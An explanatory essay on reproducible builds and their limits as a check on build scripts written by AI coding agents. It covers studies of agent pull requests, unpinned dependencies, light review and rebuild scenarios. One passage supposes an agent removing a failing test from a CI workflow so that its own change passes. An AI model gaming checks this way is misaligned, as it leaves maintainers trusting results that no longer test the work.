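# Reproducible builds as a check on build scripts written by AI agents

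## What does a reproducible build prove, and what does it take for granted?

A build is reproducible if independent parties can repeat it and get files that are identical bit for bit. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a build turns that code into a program that a computer can run. Most users do not build programs themselves but download the finished file from a distributor, such as an app store or Debian, a version of the Linux operating system that volunteers maintain. These users cannot easily tell whether the file came from the published source. If other people can repeat the build and get the same file, users have grounds for believing that it did.

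*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) traces the practice to the 1990s, when the company Cygnus made the programming tools it supported fully reproducible. Bitcoin's developers did the same in 2011 so that nobody could slip wallet-stealing code into the program that users downloaded. The makers of Tor Browser, software for anonymous browsing, followed in 2013 because they feared targeted attacks on their users. Debian's developers began work on reproducible builds the same year, and their effort grew into the Reproducible Builds project, a non-profit initiative that many other distributions have since joined.

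Cygnus had regarded mismatched files as a sign of bad development practice. Bitcoin's developers and those who came after them worried about tampering between the source and the finished program. They didn't suspect the build script, which contains the instructions for the build, because it came from developers whom users trusted anyway. Today an AI agent may write that script. An agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop with little human direction. How much a reproducible build can prove in that case depends on which of the build's inputs the comparison tests.

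### A small program and its build

An example program, `tally`, counts the words in a text file and can also read compressed files. Its source code is one C file, `tally.c`. To decompress files, it uses zlib, a library written by other people. Outside code like this is called a *dependency*. The *build* is the process that turns `tally.c` into a program the computer can run, and the resulting file is the *artefact*. Libraries and packages can also be artefacts. The compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, performs most of the build.

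Somebody has to write down how to run the compiler, and the *build script* is where they write it. For `tally` a Makefile of two lines is enough:

```
tally: tally.c
	cc -O2 -o tally tally.c -lz
```

The first line makes `tally` depend on `tally.c`. The second runs the C compiler at its second level of optimisation, links in zlib (`-lz`) and puts the result in a file named `tally`. Java projects use a `pom.xml` or a `build.gradle` for this, container images use a Dockerfile, and a large project's build script can be a substantial program itself. Even this short script contains decisions that affect the output, since a different optimisation level would give different machine code and a different source file after `-o tally` would give a different program.

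The Makefile doesn't specify a zlib version, so the build uses whichever one is on the machine. A *lock file* prevents this by recording the exact version, and often the hash, of every direct and indirect dependency. A dependency fixed in this way is *pinned*. A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters regardless of the file's size. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same program by comparing hashes.

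### The definition

Drexel and colleagues take their definition word for word from Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*. One first fixes a version of the source code and of all the build dependencies. The build process is reproducible if every build then yields bit-for-bit identical artefacts, "no matter the environment in which the build is performed". It helps to write the build as a function:

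artefact = B(s, b, d, u)

Here s is the source code, b the build script, d the declared dependencies and tools, and u the undeclared inputs. An input is declared if the script or the lock file names it exactly, such as zlib 1.3.1 or one particular release of the compiler. Everything else that can change the artefact belongs to u: the clock, the directory in which the build runs, the user's name, the order in which the disk happens to list its files. Lamb and Zacchiroli put chance in a class of its own (random numbers, or the order in which parallel processes finish), but for the comparison it has the same effect, and u can cover it too. The build is reproducible when

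B(s, b, d, u₁) = B(s, b, d, u₂) for all u₁ and u₂.

So the check holds s, b and d fixed, varies u, and tests whether the artefacts are equal. No one can try every u, so a real test samples a few environments. A match between two builds is strong evidence that the artefacts would be equal for every u only if the two environments really differed.

A small change can make a build unreproducible. If `tally` gains a version message containing `__DATE__`, which a C compiler replaces with the current date, builds on Monday and Tuesday produce different files with unrelated hashes. Drexel and colleagues tabulated 422 issues that Debian's contributors had documented by November 2023, and timestamps accounted for 30% of them, randomness for 17% and file paths for 16%. The usual fix for timestamps is `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a setting that gives the build one fixed date, typically that of the last change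 to the source. In the formula, this moves the date from u to the declared inputs. Other fixes remove the dependence on u. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe PikePDF, a library whose build script linked its source files in whatever order the disk listed them. Sorting the list first makes the order the same in every build.

The boundary between d and u is partly a human choice. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, as currently worded, requires identical artefacts from the same source code, build environment and build instructions, and leaves it to authors or distributors to define which attributes of the environment are relevant. If a distributor requires the build to run in the directory `/build`, u has one fewer variable and the test is easier to pass.

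### Builds that work, hermetic builds and reproducible builds

Developers usually check only that a project builds, meaning that B returns some artefact in the environment at hand, which is a much weaker property than reproducibility. Whether a build is *hermetic* depends on what it can reach while it runs, so this is a different kind of property, though many discussions place it between the other two. SLSA, a specification for software supply chain security, requires a hermetic build's script to declare every step, source and dependency in advance by an immutable reference, and requires the steps to run without network access. Reproducibility concerns the result, which must be bit-for-bit identical when the build is run again with the same declared inputs.

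Isolation makes u smaller but doesn't empty it. The package manager Nix runs each build in a sandbox that contains only the declared dependencies. *Is NixOS truly reproducible?* (luj.fr, 2025) gives an example of a one-line package that builds every time in this sandbox but almost never produces the same file twice, because it writes a random number into its output. Conversely, a script that downloads a data file from a website is not hermetic, but its rebuilds will match for as long as the website returns the same file.

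Measurements on Nix show that a package can build in isolation and still not be reproducible. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from snapshots dated 2017 to 2023 and compared the results with the files Nix's own servers had originally produced. Over 99% of the packages still built, but only 69% to 91%, depending on the snapshot, were bit-for-bit identical. Their follow-up, *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (2026), covers some 1.3 million builds from 2015 to 2024 and reports that the identical share rose from 35% in the early years to 93% in 2024. Nix sandboxed its builds by design at both ends of that decade, so isolation cannot explain the rise. The researchers conclude that Nix's packaging model does not by itself guarantee identical output.

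A build can also stop being reproducible over time. In a study that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in July, Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app distributor F-Droid had once confirmed as bit-for-bit reproducible. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those came out identical, so roughly 78% of the original set was still reproducible. Missing dependencies caused about three quarters of the failures. For those apps, d was still as well defined, but part of it was no longer available.

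### From publication to rejection

Reproducibility is a property of a build, and it protects people only if someone uses it in a procedure. Debian's procedure is a good one to follow step by step.

The distributor builds the package and publishes the artefact with the source, the build script and a `.buildinfo` file. According to Reproducible Builds' *Formal definition*, this file lists the sources, the artefacts and every package that took part in the build, with its exact version number. The one that Lamb and Zacchiroli print, for the Debian package `black`, lists the compiler as gcc 10.2.0 and gives the hashes of the finished files. A `.buildinfo` file is roughly like a project's lock file, except that the build machine writes it during the build rather than before.

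A rebuilder, a person or organisation independent of the distributor, then uses the record to set up a second environment with the same versions and runs the same build script on the same source. The rebuilder hashes the new artefact and publishes the hash in a signed statement. In the form Lamb and Zacchiroli give, Alice states that, given source X and environment Y, she has built a package with checksum K.

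In the last step, the user or the package manager, the program that installs software for the user, calculates the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the rebuilders' hashes before anything runs. If they don't match, the user should refuse the file. If the rebuilders disagree among themselves, Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that users might trust the hash that more than half of them report, so that an attacker would have to take over at least half of the rebuilders to get a malicious file accepted.

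The procedure targets an attacker who controls the build machine or the distribution channel and changes the program there. Such a change leaves the source clean, and people who read the source will not find it. Lamb and Zacchiroli cite the SolarWinds case, which came to light in December 2020: attackers had inserted malicious code into the company's Orion software at build time, and a severe data breach across several branches of the US government followed. In the terms of the formula, a victim of this attack receives a file that an honest run of B(s, b, d, u) would not have produced. Rebuilders whose machines the attacker does not control get something else, and the hashes differ. (They would agree if all the rebuilders shared one compromised compiler, as Drexel and colleagues point out, because the compiler belongs to d.)

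A mismatch on its own is harder to interpret than a match, because it may come from an embedded date or from an intruder. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025) observe in *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* that users cannot tell which, and so have no grounds for trusting software that does not reproduce. The project has therefore spent more than a decade removing timestamps, since a difference is a warning only when a package normally matches.

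Méndez Veiga and Hänggi argue that reproducible builds benefit users only if independent verifiers check them and package managers or app stores warn users or block files based on the results. In October 2025 they knew of no package manager or app store that did so. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) still describes Lamb and Zacchiroli's scheme as largely unimplemented, and contributes a system in which independent Nix users send signed hashes to a common database.

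Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced in May that Debian's software now keeps new packages out of "testing", the staging area for the next release, if rebuilders cannot reproduce them. It does the same to packages already there that stop being reproducible. Maintainers can apply for an exception. In June, Reproducible Builds (2026) demonstrated repro-threshold, a program that intercepts every package download on a Debian machine and allows installation only with signed confirmation from independent rebuilders. It is something for enthusiasts to set up themselves, and there are still few rebuilders. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, counted five or six rebuilding services for Debian and asked the audience whether they really wanted to place all their trust in the speaker.

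### How much of a distribution rebuilds identically

Levsen's figures of 9 May 2026 come from rebuilding the packages Debian actually distributes. In forky, the release now in preparation, the rebuilds matched for 98.3% of the packages that work on any processor and 97.2% of those for amd64, the processor type of most PCs. In trixie, the release before it, the rates were 91.7% and 95.6%.

The project also runs a stress test, with a somewhat lower result. For forky on amd64, Reproducible Builds lists 36,485 packages, or 95.4%, as reproducible. Another 3.3% built but came out different, and 0.9% did not build. In the stress test, as Lamb and Zacchiroli describe it, a machine builds each package twice in environments that differ as much as possible, with more than thirty variations, including the language, the operating system kernel and a clock set 18 months ahead for the second build. Levsen's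 service instead recreates the recorded environment as closely as it can. Gevers concedes in a follow-up message that some people call this test easy, but holds that it checks what matters to users, which is whether anyone can reproduce the files *they* run.

That seems right as a defence against tampering. The stress test is better for learning about the build script, because it samples a far wider range of u and so exposes more of the places where the script lets the environment affect the artefact. Neither rate applies to software outside the distributions. On PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, fewer than a fifth of rebuilds match bit for bit, and researchers have turned to normalised equivalence, a weaker test that removes harmless differences before comparing.

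### The build script as an input

Rebuilders use the same build script, b, as the publisher. Drexel and colleagues have their verifiers follow "the exact same build instructions" as the publisher, and Malka and colleagues list build scripts among the inputs of a Nix package, along with the source code and the dependencies. A match therefore supports the claim that this artefact was built from s using b and d, but it isn't evidence that b is right.

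If the Makefile for `tally` compiled `tally-old.c`, a superseded copy left in the folder, every rebuilder would compile the old copy too, and every hash would agree. Exposing the mistake would require comparing B(s, b, d, u) with B(s, b′, d, u), where b′ is a correct script, but the procedure contains no b′. In a paper that Reproducible Builds included in its June report, Muto and Suzaki object more broadly that rebuilders cannot verify that a build ran with the intended tools and inputs, and may reproduce an unintended or compromised build without noticing. The project's own members acknowledge this kind of limit. Levsen says in the same talk that insecure software remains insecure even if it builds reproducibly.

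Comparing two builds can reveal only those faults in a build script that make the artefact differ between builds. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe one such fault in GBrowse, a viewer for genome annotations, which failed Debian's reproducibility test. The project's comparison tool traced the difference to a configuration file containing a secret key. The key was generated during the build, so everyone who installed the finished package received the same one. Lamb and Zacchiroli doubt that anyone would have easily found the flaw another way. The test revealed it only because the key was random. If the author had typed a fixed key into the build script, the two builds would have matched, even though users would have been just as exposed.

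Confidence in the inputs therefore has to come from outside the procedure. According to Lamb and Zacchiroli, people come to trust a given version of a program by relying on an audit of its source code or, "more likely, by implicitly trusting its developers". Their example is version 5.11.5 of the Linux kernel, which people trust because Linus Torvalds signed it. People normally trust the build script in the same way, since it comes with the source or from the distribution's package maintainer. This is at least natural when a person wrote the script by hand, because the author presumably knew the program and had a reason for each line. When an agent wrote the script, a signature still identifies the developer who accepted it, but it is not evidence that the developer read it.

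## What faults do AI agents put into build scripts, and how often?

Most of the evidence on agents' build scripts comes from GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's open-source code. An agent there proposes its edits in a *pull request*, as an outside contributor would, and a maintainer of the project accepts (*merges*) or rejects them. AIDev, a public dataset, contains about 933,000 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Several research groups have searched it for faults, but most used the same subset of 33,596 pull requests to popular projects, so their results are not fully independent of one another.

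### What a scanner finds in edited build files

In *AI builds, We Analyze*, Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026) looked for *build smells*, patterns in a build script that signal a likely maintenance or security problem, such as a password typed into the script. They selected agents' pull requests that changed a script for Maven or Gradle, which build mostly Java programs, or for CMake or Make, which build mostly C and C++. After removing false matches by hand, they had 387 pull requests, which changed or created 945 build files. They scanned each file before and after the agent's change with Sniffer, a program that searches a build script's text for smells without running the script. Any new smell must therefore have come in with the pull request.

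Sniffer found no smells in 824 of the 945 files, either before or after the agent's edits. Another 24 files kept the smells they already had, 31 improved, and 66, or 7%, got new ones. Ghammam and Almukhtar read 100 of the clean files and found that most of the edits were simple, such as raising a version number, and gave the agent little chance to do harm. The 7% rate therefore applies to mostly small edits. The 66 files gained 364 smells in total, an average of about 5.5 each.

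| Smell | What Sniffer looks for | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wildcard usage | a pattern such as `+` or `*` where an exact name or version could stand | 97 |
| Lack of error handling | a script that carries on after a step fails | 63 |
| Deprecated dependencies | outside code that nobody maintains any more | 60 |
| Complexity | build logic that is hard to follow | 27 |
| Outdated dependencies | an old version of outside code | 27 |
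| Hardcoded paths or URLs | a fixed location on a disk or on the web | 25 |
| Suspicious comments | notes that hint at unfinished or faulty work | 23 |
| Missing version | a dependency with no version at all | 19 |
| Duplicates | the same code or dependency twice | 15 |
| Hardcoded credentials | a password or key in the script | 5 |
| Insecure URLs | a download over an unencrypted connection | 2 |
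| Inconsistent dependency management | conflicting treatment of dependencies | 1 |

Many of these faults don't affect whether a rebuild matches. A duplicated line, for example, is the same for every rebuilder. But 141 of the 364 are wildcards, missing versions or hardcoded locations, which let something outside the script change the artefact.

Ghammam and Almukhtar attribute the 97 wildcards to version patterns. If a Gradle script specifies version `1.+` of a library, the build uses whichever 1.x release is newest that day. That may not be true of all 97. Tamanna, Chandrani and colleagues, who wrote Sniffer, found in *Your Build Scripts Stink* (2025) that wildcards were the most common smell in Makefiles, which seldom name versions and usually use wildcards to select files, as in `*.c`. Selecting files this way can also cause problems for a rebuild, as PikePDF's unsorted list of source files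 did, but it is not an unpinned dependency.

The rate of added smells varied widely between agents. Copilot added 226 smells in 266 files (85 per hundred files), Cursor 60 in 155 (39), Codex 53 in 326 (16) and Devin 23 in 195 (12). Two smells are missing from this breakdown. Claude Code added none, but it had touched only three files, too few to judge it by. These figures don't rank the agents by skill, because users choose which tasks to give them, and a few large pull requests could account for much of Copilot's total.

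Agents also removed 54 smells across the 31 improved files. Ghammam and Almukhtar judged about 65% of these removals to be deliberate cleanup. For example, Copilot moved the passwords in one Gradle script into the project's settings. Still, the agents added nearly seven smells for each one they removed.

The study relies on a single scanner, which raises some false alarms, and it has no control group of human pull requests.

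### Versions that nobody fixed

The smell count covers whatever agents edited, while *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examines whether agents name a version when they add a new dependency. Twist and Zhang searched 26,760 pull requests in four languages and found that only 345 (1.3%) added any dependencies. Those 345 added 2,128 dependencies, many of them in a few pull requests that set up entirely new projects. The agents named a version for 75.0% of these dependencies.

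The rate was 100% in Go, 100% in TypeScript and JavaScript (which Twist and Zhang count together), 82.5% in Python and 46.9% in C#. Go's figure is weak evidence about the agents, because Go's dependency file requires a version on every line. The C# figure may be too low, because some C# projects keep all their versions in one central file. Twist and Zhang consider the overall result good practice. They contrast it with earlier work in which language models mentioned versions in only about 9% of conversations about libraries, though they say the two figures are not directly comparable.

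A rebuild needs the exact version of each dependency, but Twist and Zhang count any version constraint. Some of the 75% are not pinned, because a constraint such as `pandas<2.0` allows every release of pandas below 2.0. Twist and Zhang also ignored lock files, which may pin dependencies that the main list leaves open. The true share of pinned dependencies could therefore be lower or higher than 75%.

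Versions are specified even more loosely in the files that surround a build. Many projects use *continuous integration* (CI), a service that builds and tests each proposed change by following a workflow file in the project. These workflows reuse steps that other people wrote, and a Dockerfile starts from an image that someone else built. Both usually refer to the reused part by a tag such as `v4` or `latest`. The owner can move the tag to different content at any time, so the same line may fetch something else next month.

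Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, examined such files in 4,022 agent pull requests from AIDev and found at least one security smell in 38.9% of them. A category consisting mostly of movable tags and unpinned installations accounted for 82.3% of the smells. The researchers used two language models to detect smells and counted anything either model flagged. On 376 hand-labelled changes, about 91% of the flags were correct, and the models caught about 78% of the smells. The paper reports flag rates of 53.6% for pull requests of 1,000 lines or more and 87.6% for CI and Docker files.

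The 38.9% is not directly comparable with Ghammam and Almukhtar's 7%. The 7% is a share of files, while the 38.9% is a share of pull requests, which often change several files. The studies also used different detectors and covered different file types, and those file types have different conventions. A Maven script normally gives a version for each dependency, whereas people who write workflows by hand routinely use movable tags. Sakib and colleagues had no human sample for comparison, so the agents they studied may simply have been following the usual practice on the platform, though that would not help anyone trying to rebuild the software.

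### Scripts that do not run

A script with several smells can still work. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) tested whether projects that agents had written from scratch would run. They gave the same 100 tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini. Each prompt asked for a complete list of dependencies with their versions and told the agent to make the project "100% reproducible". For each of the 300 projects, they reset a machine to a clean copy of Ubuntu, installed only what the agent had declared, and started the program. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran without any help.

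| Language | Claude Code | Gemini | Codex | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python (40 tasks) | 80.0% | 100.0% | 87.5% | 89.2% |
| JavaScript (35 tasks) | 60.0% | 71.4% | 54.3% | 61.9% |
| Java (25 tasks) | 80.0% | 28.0% | 24.0% | 44.0% |

Vangala and colleagues blame Java's low success rate on its build script. A Python project needs only a flat list of packages, while Maven's `pom.xml` has nested sections, several kinds of dependency and rules for resolving version conflicts. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Code succeeded on 80% of the Java tasks with the same format.

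The 95 failures cannot all be attributed to the build scripts. Bugs in the generated code caused 50 of them, a category that mixes ordinary programming mistakes with malformed Maven files and wrong file paths. Another 16 projects were too garbled to process. Only 10 failed because the agent had not declared a required package.

Vangala and colleagues call a project reproducible if it runs in a clean environment, which is a weaker test than a bit-for-bit rebuild. Their test checks whether B(s, b, d, u) gives a working program in one environment u, while a rebuild checks whether two different environments give the same file. A program that embeds the current date would pass their test but fail a rebuild on a different date.

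The study also compared d, the declared dependencies, with the packages that projects loaded when they ran. A typical Python project declared 3 packages and loaded 37. One machine-learning project declared scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib, and loaded 52. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the paper puts the ratio of loaded to declared packages in Python projects at about 12 in its text and 2.5 in its chart. Some gap is normal, and a human programmer's list would be short too, because packages depend on other packages that the installer fetches automatically. But unless a lock file records the typical project's other 34 packages, their versions aren't fixed and they become undeclared inputs.

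Changes to existing CI workflows do better than new projects, at least by the same kind of measure. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that CI files made up only about 1% of the files agents changed in AIDev. Across 99,930 workflow runs, 75.6% succeeded when the pull request had changed a workflow and 74.9% when it had not. On the face of it, this supports Ghaleb's conclusion that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code.

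A pull request that edits a workflow also edits the procedure that tests the pull request, a problem that Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) call circular verification in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*. If the agent drops a failing test from the workflow, the run succeeds, so a pass from a workflow that the agent has just rewritten is not independent evidence that the build is sound.

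### Are people any better?

It is hard to establish whether agents make these mistakes more often than people do. The nearest thing to a human baseline for build scripts is the survey for which Tamanna and colleagues built Sniffer. They scanned 5,882 existing scripts from 4,877 projects and found 10,895 smells, or nearly two per script. The agents that Ghammam and Almukhtar studied added about 0.4 per file, but those smells came from single pull requests, while an existing script has collected its smells over its whole life. The two samples are also too different for a comparison. Sniffer found no smells in 87% of the files that the agents edited. A few very bad scripts may have pulled up the survey's average, or AIDev's projects may be tidier than most.

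*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compares the dependency versions that agents and people chose, using 117,062 changes to dependency lists from pull requests in the same 2,807 projects. When agents added or updated a dependency, 2.46% of the versions they chose had a security flaw that was already public at the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was available for most of these vulnerable choices, 87% for agents and 83% for people. However, 37% of the agents' vulnerable versions needed an upgrade to a new major version, which often breaks existing code, compared with 13% of the people's.

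Singla and colleagues also compared flaws introduced with flaws fixed. The agents introduced 924 and fixed 826, while the people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. The difference may reflect their tasks more than their ability. Someone repairing a known flaw will naturally fix more flaws than someone adding a feature, and Singla and colleagues say they do not know whether the agents and the people had the same kinds of task. Different tasks could also affect the 2.46% and 1.64% figures, though less.

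Studies disagree even on how many dependencies agents add. Singla and colleagues' figures imply about 24,000, while Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 in the same subset of AIDev. Part of the difference is that Singla and colleagues covered more languages, and the rest presumably comes from how each group's software detected new dependencies. I would trust the percentages within each study more than any estimate of how often agents add dependencies.

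The results for application code are different. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared agents' pull requests with human ones from the same projects and months. Security smells appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's, and hardcoded credentials in 0.9% and 2.2%. Differences among the agents were larger. Within 90 days, projects reversed 6.1% of Codex's changes, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. These figures cover Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code rather than build scripts, so they are only indirect evidence, but they make it harder to assume that agents are careless in general.

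Some of the smells in agents' pull requests come from people. Sakib and colleagues examined 272 suspected passwords and keys in these pull requests and judged 74 to be genuine. People working alongside the agents had added about two thirds of those 74.

### How closely people review the changes

A fault matters less if a reviewer catches it before the merge. In Ghammam and Almukhtar's sample, maintainers merged 238 of the 387 pull requests (61.4%), mostly without editing them. They often merged as soon as the automatic checks had passed, with a comment no longer than "LGTM" (looks good to me). The 61.4% covers all the pull requests, including the many that added no smells, so the rate for faulty scripts may differ. Ghaleb found slightly more caution about CI files, with maintainers merging 67.8% of the pull requests that changed them and 71.8% of the rest.

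Soualhi and Suleiman measured review more directly and compared agent pull requests with human ones. They counted a merge as silent if nobody but the author had commented on the pull request or formally reviewed it. They looked at merged agent pull requests that changed both application code and deployment files, such as CI workflows and Dockerfiles. Of these, 43.1% were silent in a sample of 687 from AIDev, and 56.2% were silent in a sample of 80 from a second dataset, MOSAIC-3M. Half of the silent merges took less than about half an hour. In a matched sample of 79 human pull requests of the same kind, 19.0% were silent.

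These pull requests might come from maintainers who use agents on their own projects and don't expect a review, so Soualhi and Suleiman looked separately at contributors who had no right to change the project themselves. In this group, other people reviewed 82.7% of the human pull requests and 63.6% of the agents'. After adjustment for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds of a review were 63.7% lower for an agent's pull request.

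It is less clear whether reviewers check more carefully when an agent changes deployment files. In AIDev, the review rate rose from 47.5% to 53.1% when the pull request included such files. In MOSAIC-3M, it fell from 52.5% to 36.2%, but that result is uncertain because it is based on only 80 pairs of pull requests.

A pull request merged without comment may still have been reviewed. A maintainer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say, and the person who instructed the agent may have checked its work before the pull request was opened. GitHub doesn't record either. The real passwords and keys in Sakib and colleagues' sample are better evidence of inattention, because they were problems a reviewer could have found. Reviewers and security tools together flagged 14 of the 74.

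### How common the faults are

The fault rate seems to depend mainly on how much the agent writes. Routine edits to existing build scripts rarely add a smell, large pull requests often contain one, and about a third of the projects that agents wrote from scratch did not run. The most common problem for rebuilds is dependencies without a fixed version. This is the best-supported finding, because Sniffer and the language-model judges both detected the problem using different methods on different kinds of file.

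The rates are much less certain for the agents now in use, because all the agents in these studies date from 2025 and their successors are stronger. None of the researchers gave the same build task to agents and to people, as a fair comparison would need. They read the scripts or ran them once, but did not build an artefact twice and compare the results. They therefore did not measure how many agent-written scripts would pass a bit-for-bit rebuild, and one can only infer the likely effects from the faults.

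## What does a rebuild show when a script has hardcoded paths, URLs or unpinned dependencies?

A build can be written as artefact = B(s, b, d, u), where s is the source code, b the build script, d the declared inputs and u the undeclared ones. This formula largely explains how hardcoded paths, URLs and unpinned dependencies affect a rebuild. Only u can differ between the publisher's build, B(s, b, d, u₁), and the rebuild, B(s, b, d, u₂), so any difference between the artefacts must come from a difference between u₁ and u₂.

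A rebuild exposes a fault in the build script only if the fault makes the artefact depend on an undeclared input and that input differs between the two builds. If one of the builds stops with an error, that counts as a difference, because it produces no artefact. Even when both conditions hold, the artefacts can match by chance, for example if a new release of a library changes only its documentation.

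Unpinned dependencies, the content a URL returns at build time and the file at a hardcoded path are all part of u. A script that uses any of these can meet the first condition. Whether the second is met depends on when and where the rebuilder chooses to build. As with Debian's two kinds of test, a rebuilder looking for tampering keeps u₂ close to u₁, while one checking the script makes them differ more.

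### One script, four rebuilds

An agent might extend the Makefile for `tally`, the word-counting program, like this:

```
tally: tally.c
	apt-get update && apt-get install -y zlib1g-dev
	curl -fsSo stopwords.h https://example.org/stopwords.h
	cc -O2 -include /opt/shared/config.h -o tally tally.c -l:libz.a
```

The `apt-get` line installs the zlib library from Debian's package repository without specifying a version, so the build uses the newest one available. The `curl` line downloads a list of common words for `tally` to skip, and nothing checks its contents. The last line compiles the program with settings from `/opt/shared/config.h`, a file outside the project that happened to exist in the agent's environment.

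The last line also uses `-l:libz.a` to copy zlib's code into `tally`. With the usual `-lz`, zlib stays in a separate file that `tally` loads when it runs. A new zlib release can then leave `tally` unchanged, in which case a rebuild won't show that the zlib version is unpinned.

The table gives the result of four rebuilds for each fault, assuming the script has no other faults. It also assumes that the original build ran in a container (an isolated environment started from a stored image of a file system), that all the builds use the same compiler, and that nothing else, such as a timestamp, affects the comparison.

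| Fault | Same container, at once | Another directory and machine, same day | Same container, three months later | Same container, network off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded path | Match | Failed build or mismatch | Match | Match |
| Unchecked URL | Match | Match | Match, mismatch or failed build | Failed build |
| Unpinned zlib | Match | Match | Mismatch if there is a new version | Failed build |

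Rebuilding in the same container never reveals the hardcoded path, because the image always contains the same `config.h`. On another machine the file is probably missing, and the compiler stops with an error. If that machine has a different file at that path, the build succeeds but the artefacts differ. Moving the project to another directory on the same machine would not reveal the problem, since an absolute path leads to the same file from any directory.

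The URL returns the same list to both machines on the same day, unless the website sends different files to different visitors. Three months later, the rebuild matches if the list is unchanged, differs if someone has edited it, and fails if the page is gone. With the network off, `curl` cannot download anything and the build stops.

Two builds on the same day almost always get the same version of zlib from the package repository. Builds three months apart get different versions if Debian has published an update in between. Without a network, `apt-get` cannot fetch the package, but if the image already contained zlib, the build could run offline and would match.

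No single rebuild reveals all three faults. Rebuilding on another machine catches a hardcoded path, and rebuilding offline catches a hardcoded URL or an unpinned dependency without waiting for the remote files to change. But an offline failure is weak evidence of a fault, because a properly pinned dependency may also need to be downloaded. Nix, a package manager that builds in a sandbox, avoids this problem by allowing a download only if the package definition already gives the file's hash (Monis, Schwaighofer and colleagues, *Vibenix*, 2026). If a build fails in the sandbox because it has no network access, it was trying to fetch something the package definition doesn't declare.

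One fault can also hide another. If the whole script runs offline, it stops at `apt-get`, and nobody finds the URL problem until someone fixes the zlib line.

### When a standard environment hides the fault

The most misleading result in the table is the hardcoded path's match in the same container. If `config.h` belongs to an image that a company uses for all its builds, rebuilders could run this image on a hundred different machines and get the same artefact each time, even though the script fails in any other environment.

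Whether this is a false pass depends partly on the boundary between d and u. If the publisher names the image by its hash, the image is a declared input, and so is every file in it. If the publisher names it only by a movable tag, the rebuilds will match until the image's owner edits `config.h`. In both cases, nothing in the script shows where the file comes from.

Large rebuilding efforts have standardised their environments for good reasons. Fixing the build path removes many harmless mismatches, but it also conceals any script that works only in that one directory. Bitcoin and Tor Browser used a system called Gitian, which ran every build in a virtual machine with the same kernel, user and build path, according to *Stretching reproducible builds* (Levsen, 2015). Debian's wiki describes most of the distribution's packages as reproducible "under a fixed build-path and environment". The first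 mass rebuild of Debian packages varied both the time and the build path, and Reproducible Builds reports that only 24% of 5,240 packages matched.

Reproducible Builds' *Adding build variance* recommends looking for such scripts with reprotest, a program that rebuilds a project while varying the build conditions. The reprotest manual that Arch Linux publishes lists these conditions, which include the build path, the user's home directory, the host name, the time zone, the number of processors and the order in which the disk lists its files.

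These variations are good at exposing hardcoded paths but not unpinned downloads. reprotest can change the machine's clock, but both builds still download the package versions available today.

### How soon an unpinned dependency changes

A simple model gives an idea of how long a rebuilder would have to wait. Suppose a dependency has a new release every 30 days on average, and that a release is equally likely at any moment. Divide the t days between two builds into n short intervals. The chance of a release in any one of them is about t/(30n), so the chance of no release in any of them is (1 − t/(30n))ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−t/30). The two builds therefore pick different versions with probability

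P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/30)

With 20 unpinned dependencies, the builds agree only if none of the 20 has a new release. If the releases are independent, the probability of at least one difference is 1 − e^(−20t/30).

| Time between the builds | One unpinned dependency | 20 unpinned dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| 1 day | 3.3% | 49% |
| 1 week | 21% | 99% |
| 90 days | 95% | Almost 100% |

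If a script has one unpinned dependency, a rebuild within the hour will almost certainly miss it. Even if the script has 20, the rebuild will usually miss them all. A service that rebuilds each package as soon as it appears can therefore record a match for a script that will give a different result the following week.

The model assumes that the build always takes the newest release, that the script accepts every release and that each one changes the artefact. It also assumes a steady rate, which real projects don't have. *Opportunities and Security Risks of Technical Leverage* (Samaana, Costa and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,042 releases of 142 popular libraries on npm, the public store of JavaScript packages. The mean interval between releases was 23 days, so 30 is a reasonable order of magnitude for popular libraries. But the median was 6 days, and random releases at a steady rate with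 the same mean would have a median of about 16.

Some of that gap arises because the busiest libraries contribute the most releases. The rest suggests that releases come in bursts with long pauses between them. If so, two builds a week apart are likely to fall in the same pause, and the chance that they differ would be lower than the model's estimate.

Version ranges also make a build change less often. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) explains npm's notation. The constraint `^8.3.5` accepts any version from 8.3.5 up to but not including 9.0.0, `~1.21.0` accepts 1.21.0 and later patches of 1.21, and `>=5.0.0` accepts 5.0.0 and everything newer. npm installs the latest version in the range, so a project with `^8.3.5` doesn't get version 9, but its build changes with every minor or patch release of version 8.

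Twist and Zhang found that agents gave a version for 75.0% of the dependencies they added. In JavaScript projects, npm may have written some of those version constraints itself, because `npm install` records a `^` range by default when it adds a package.

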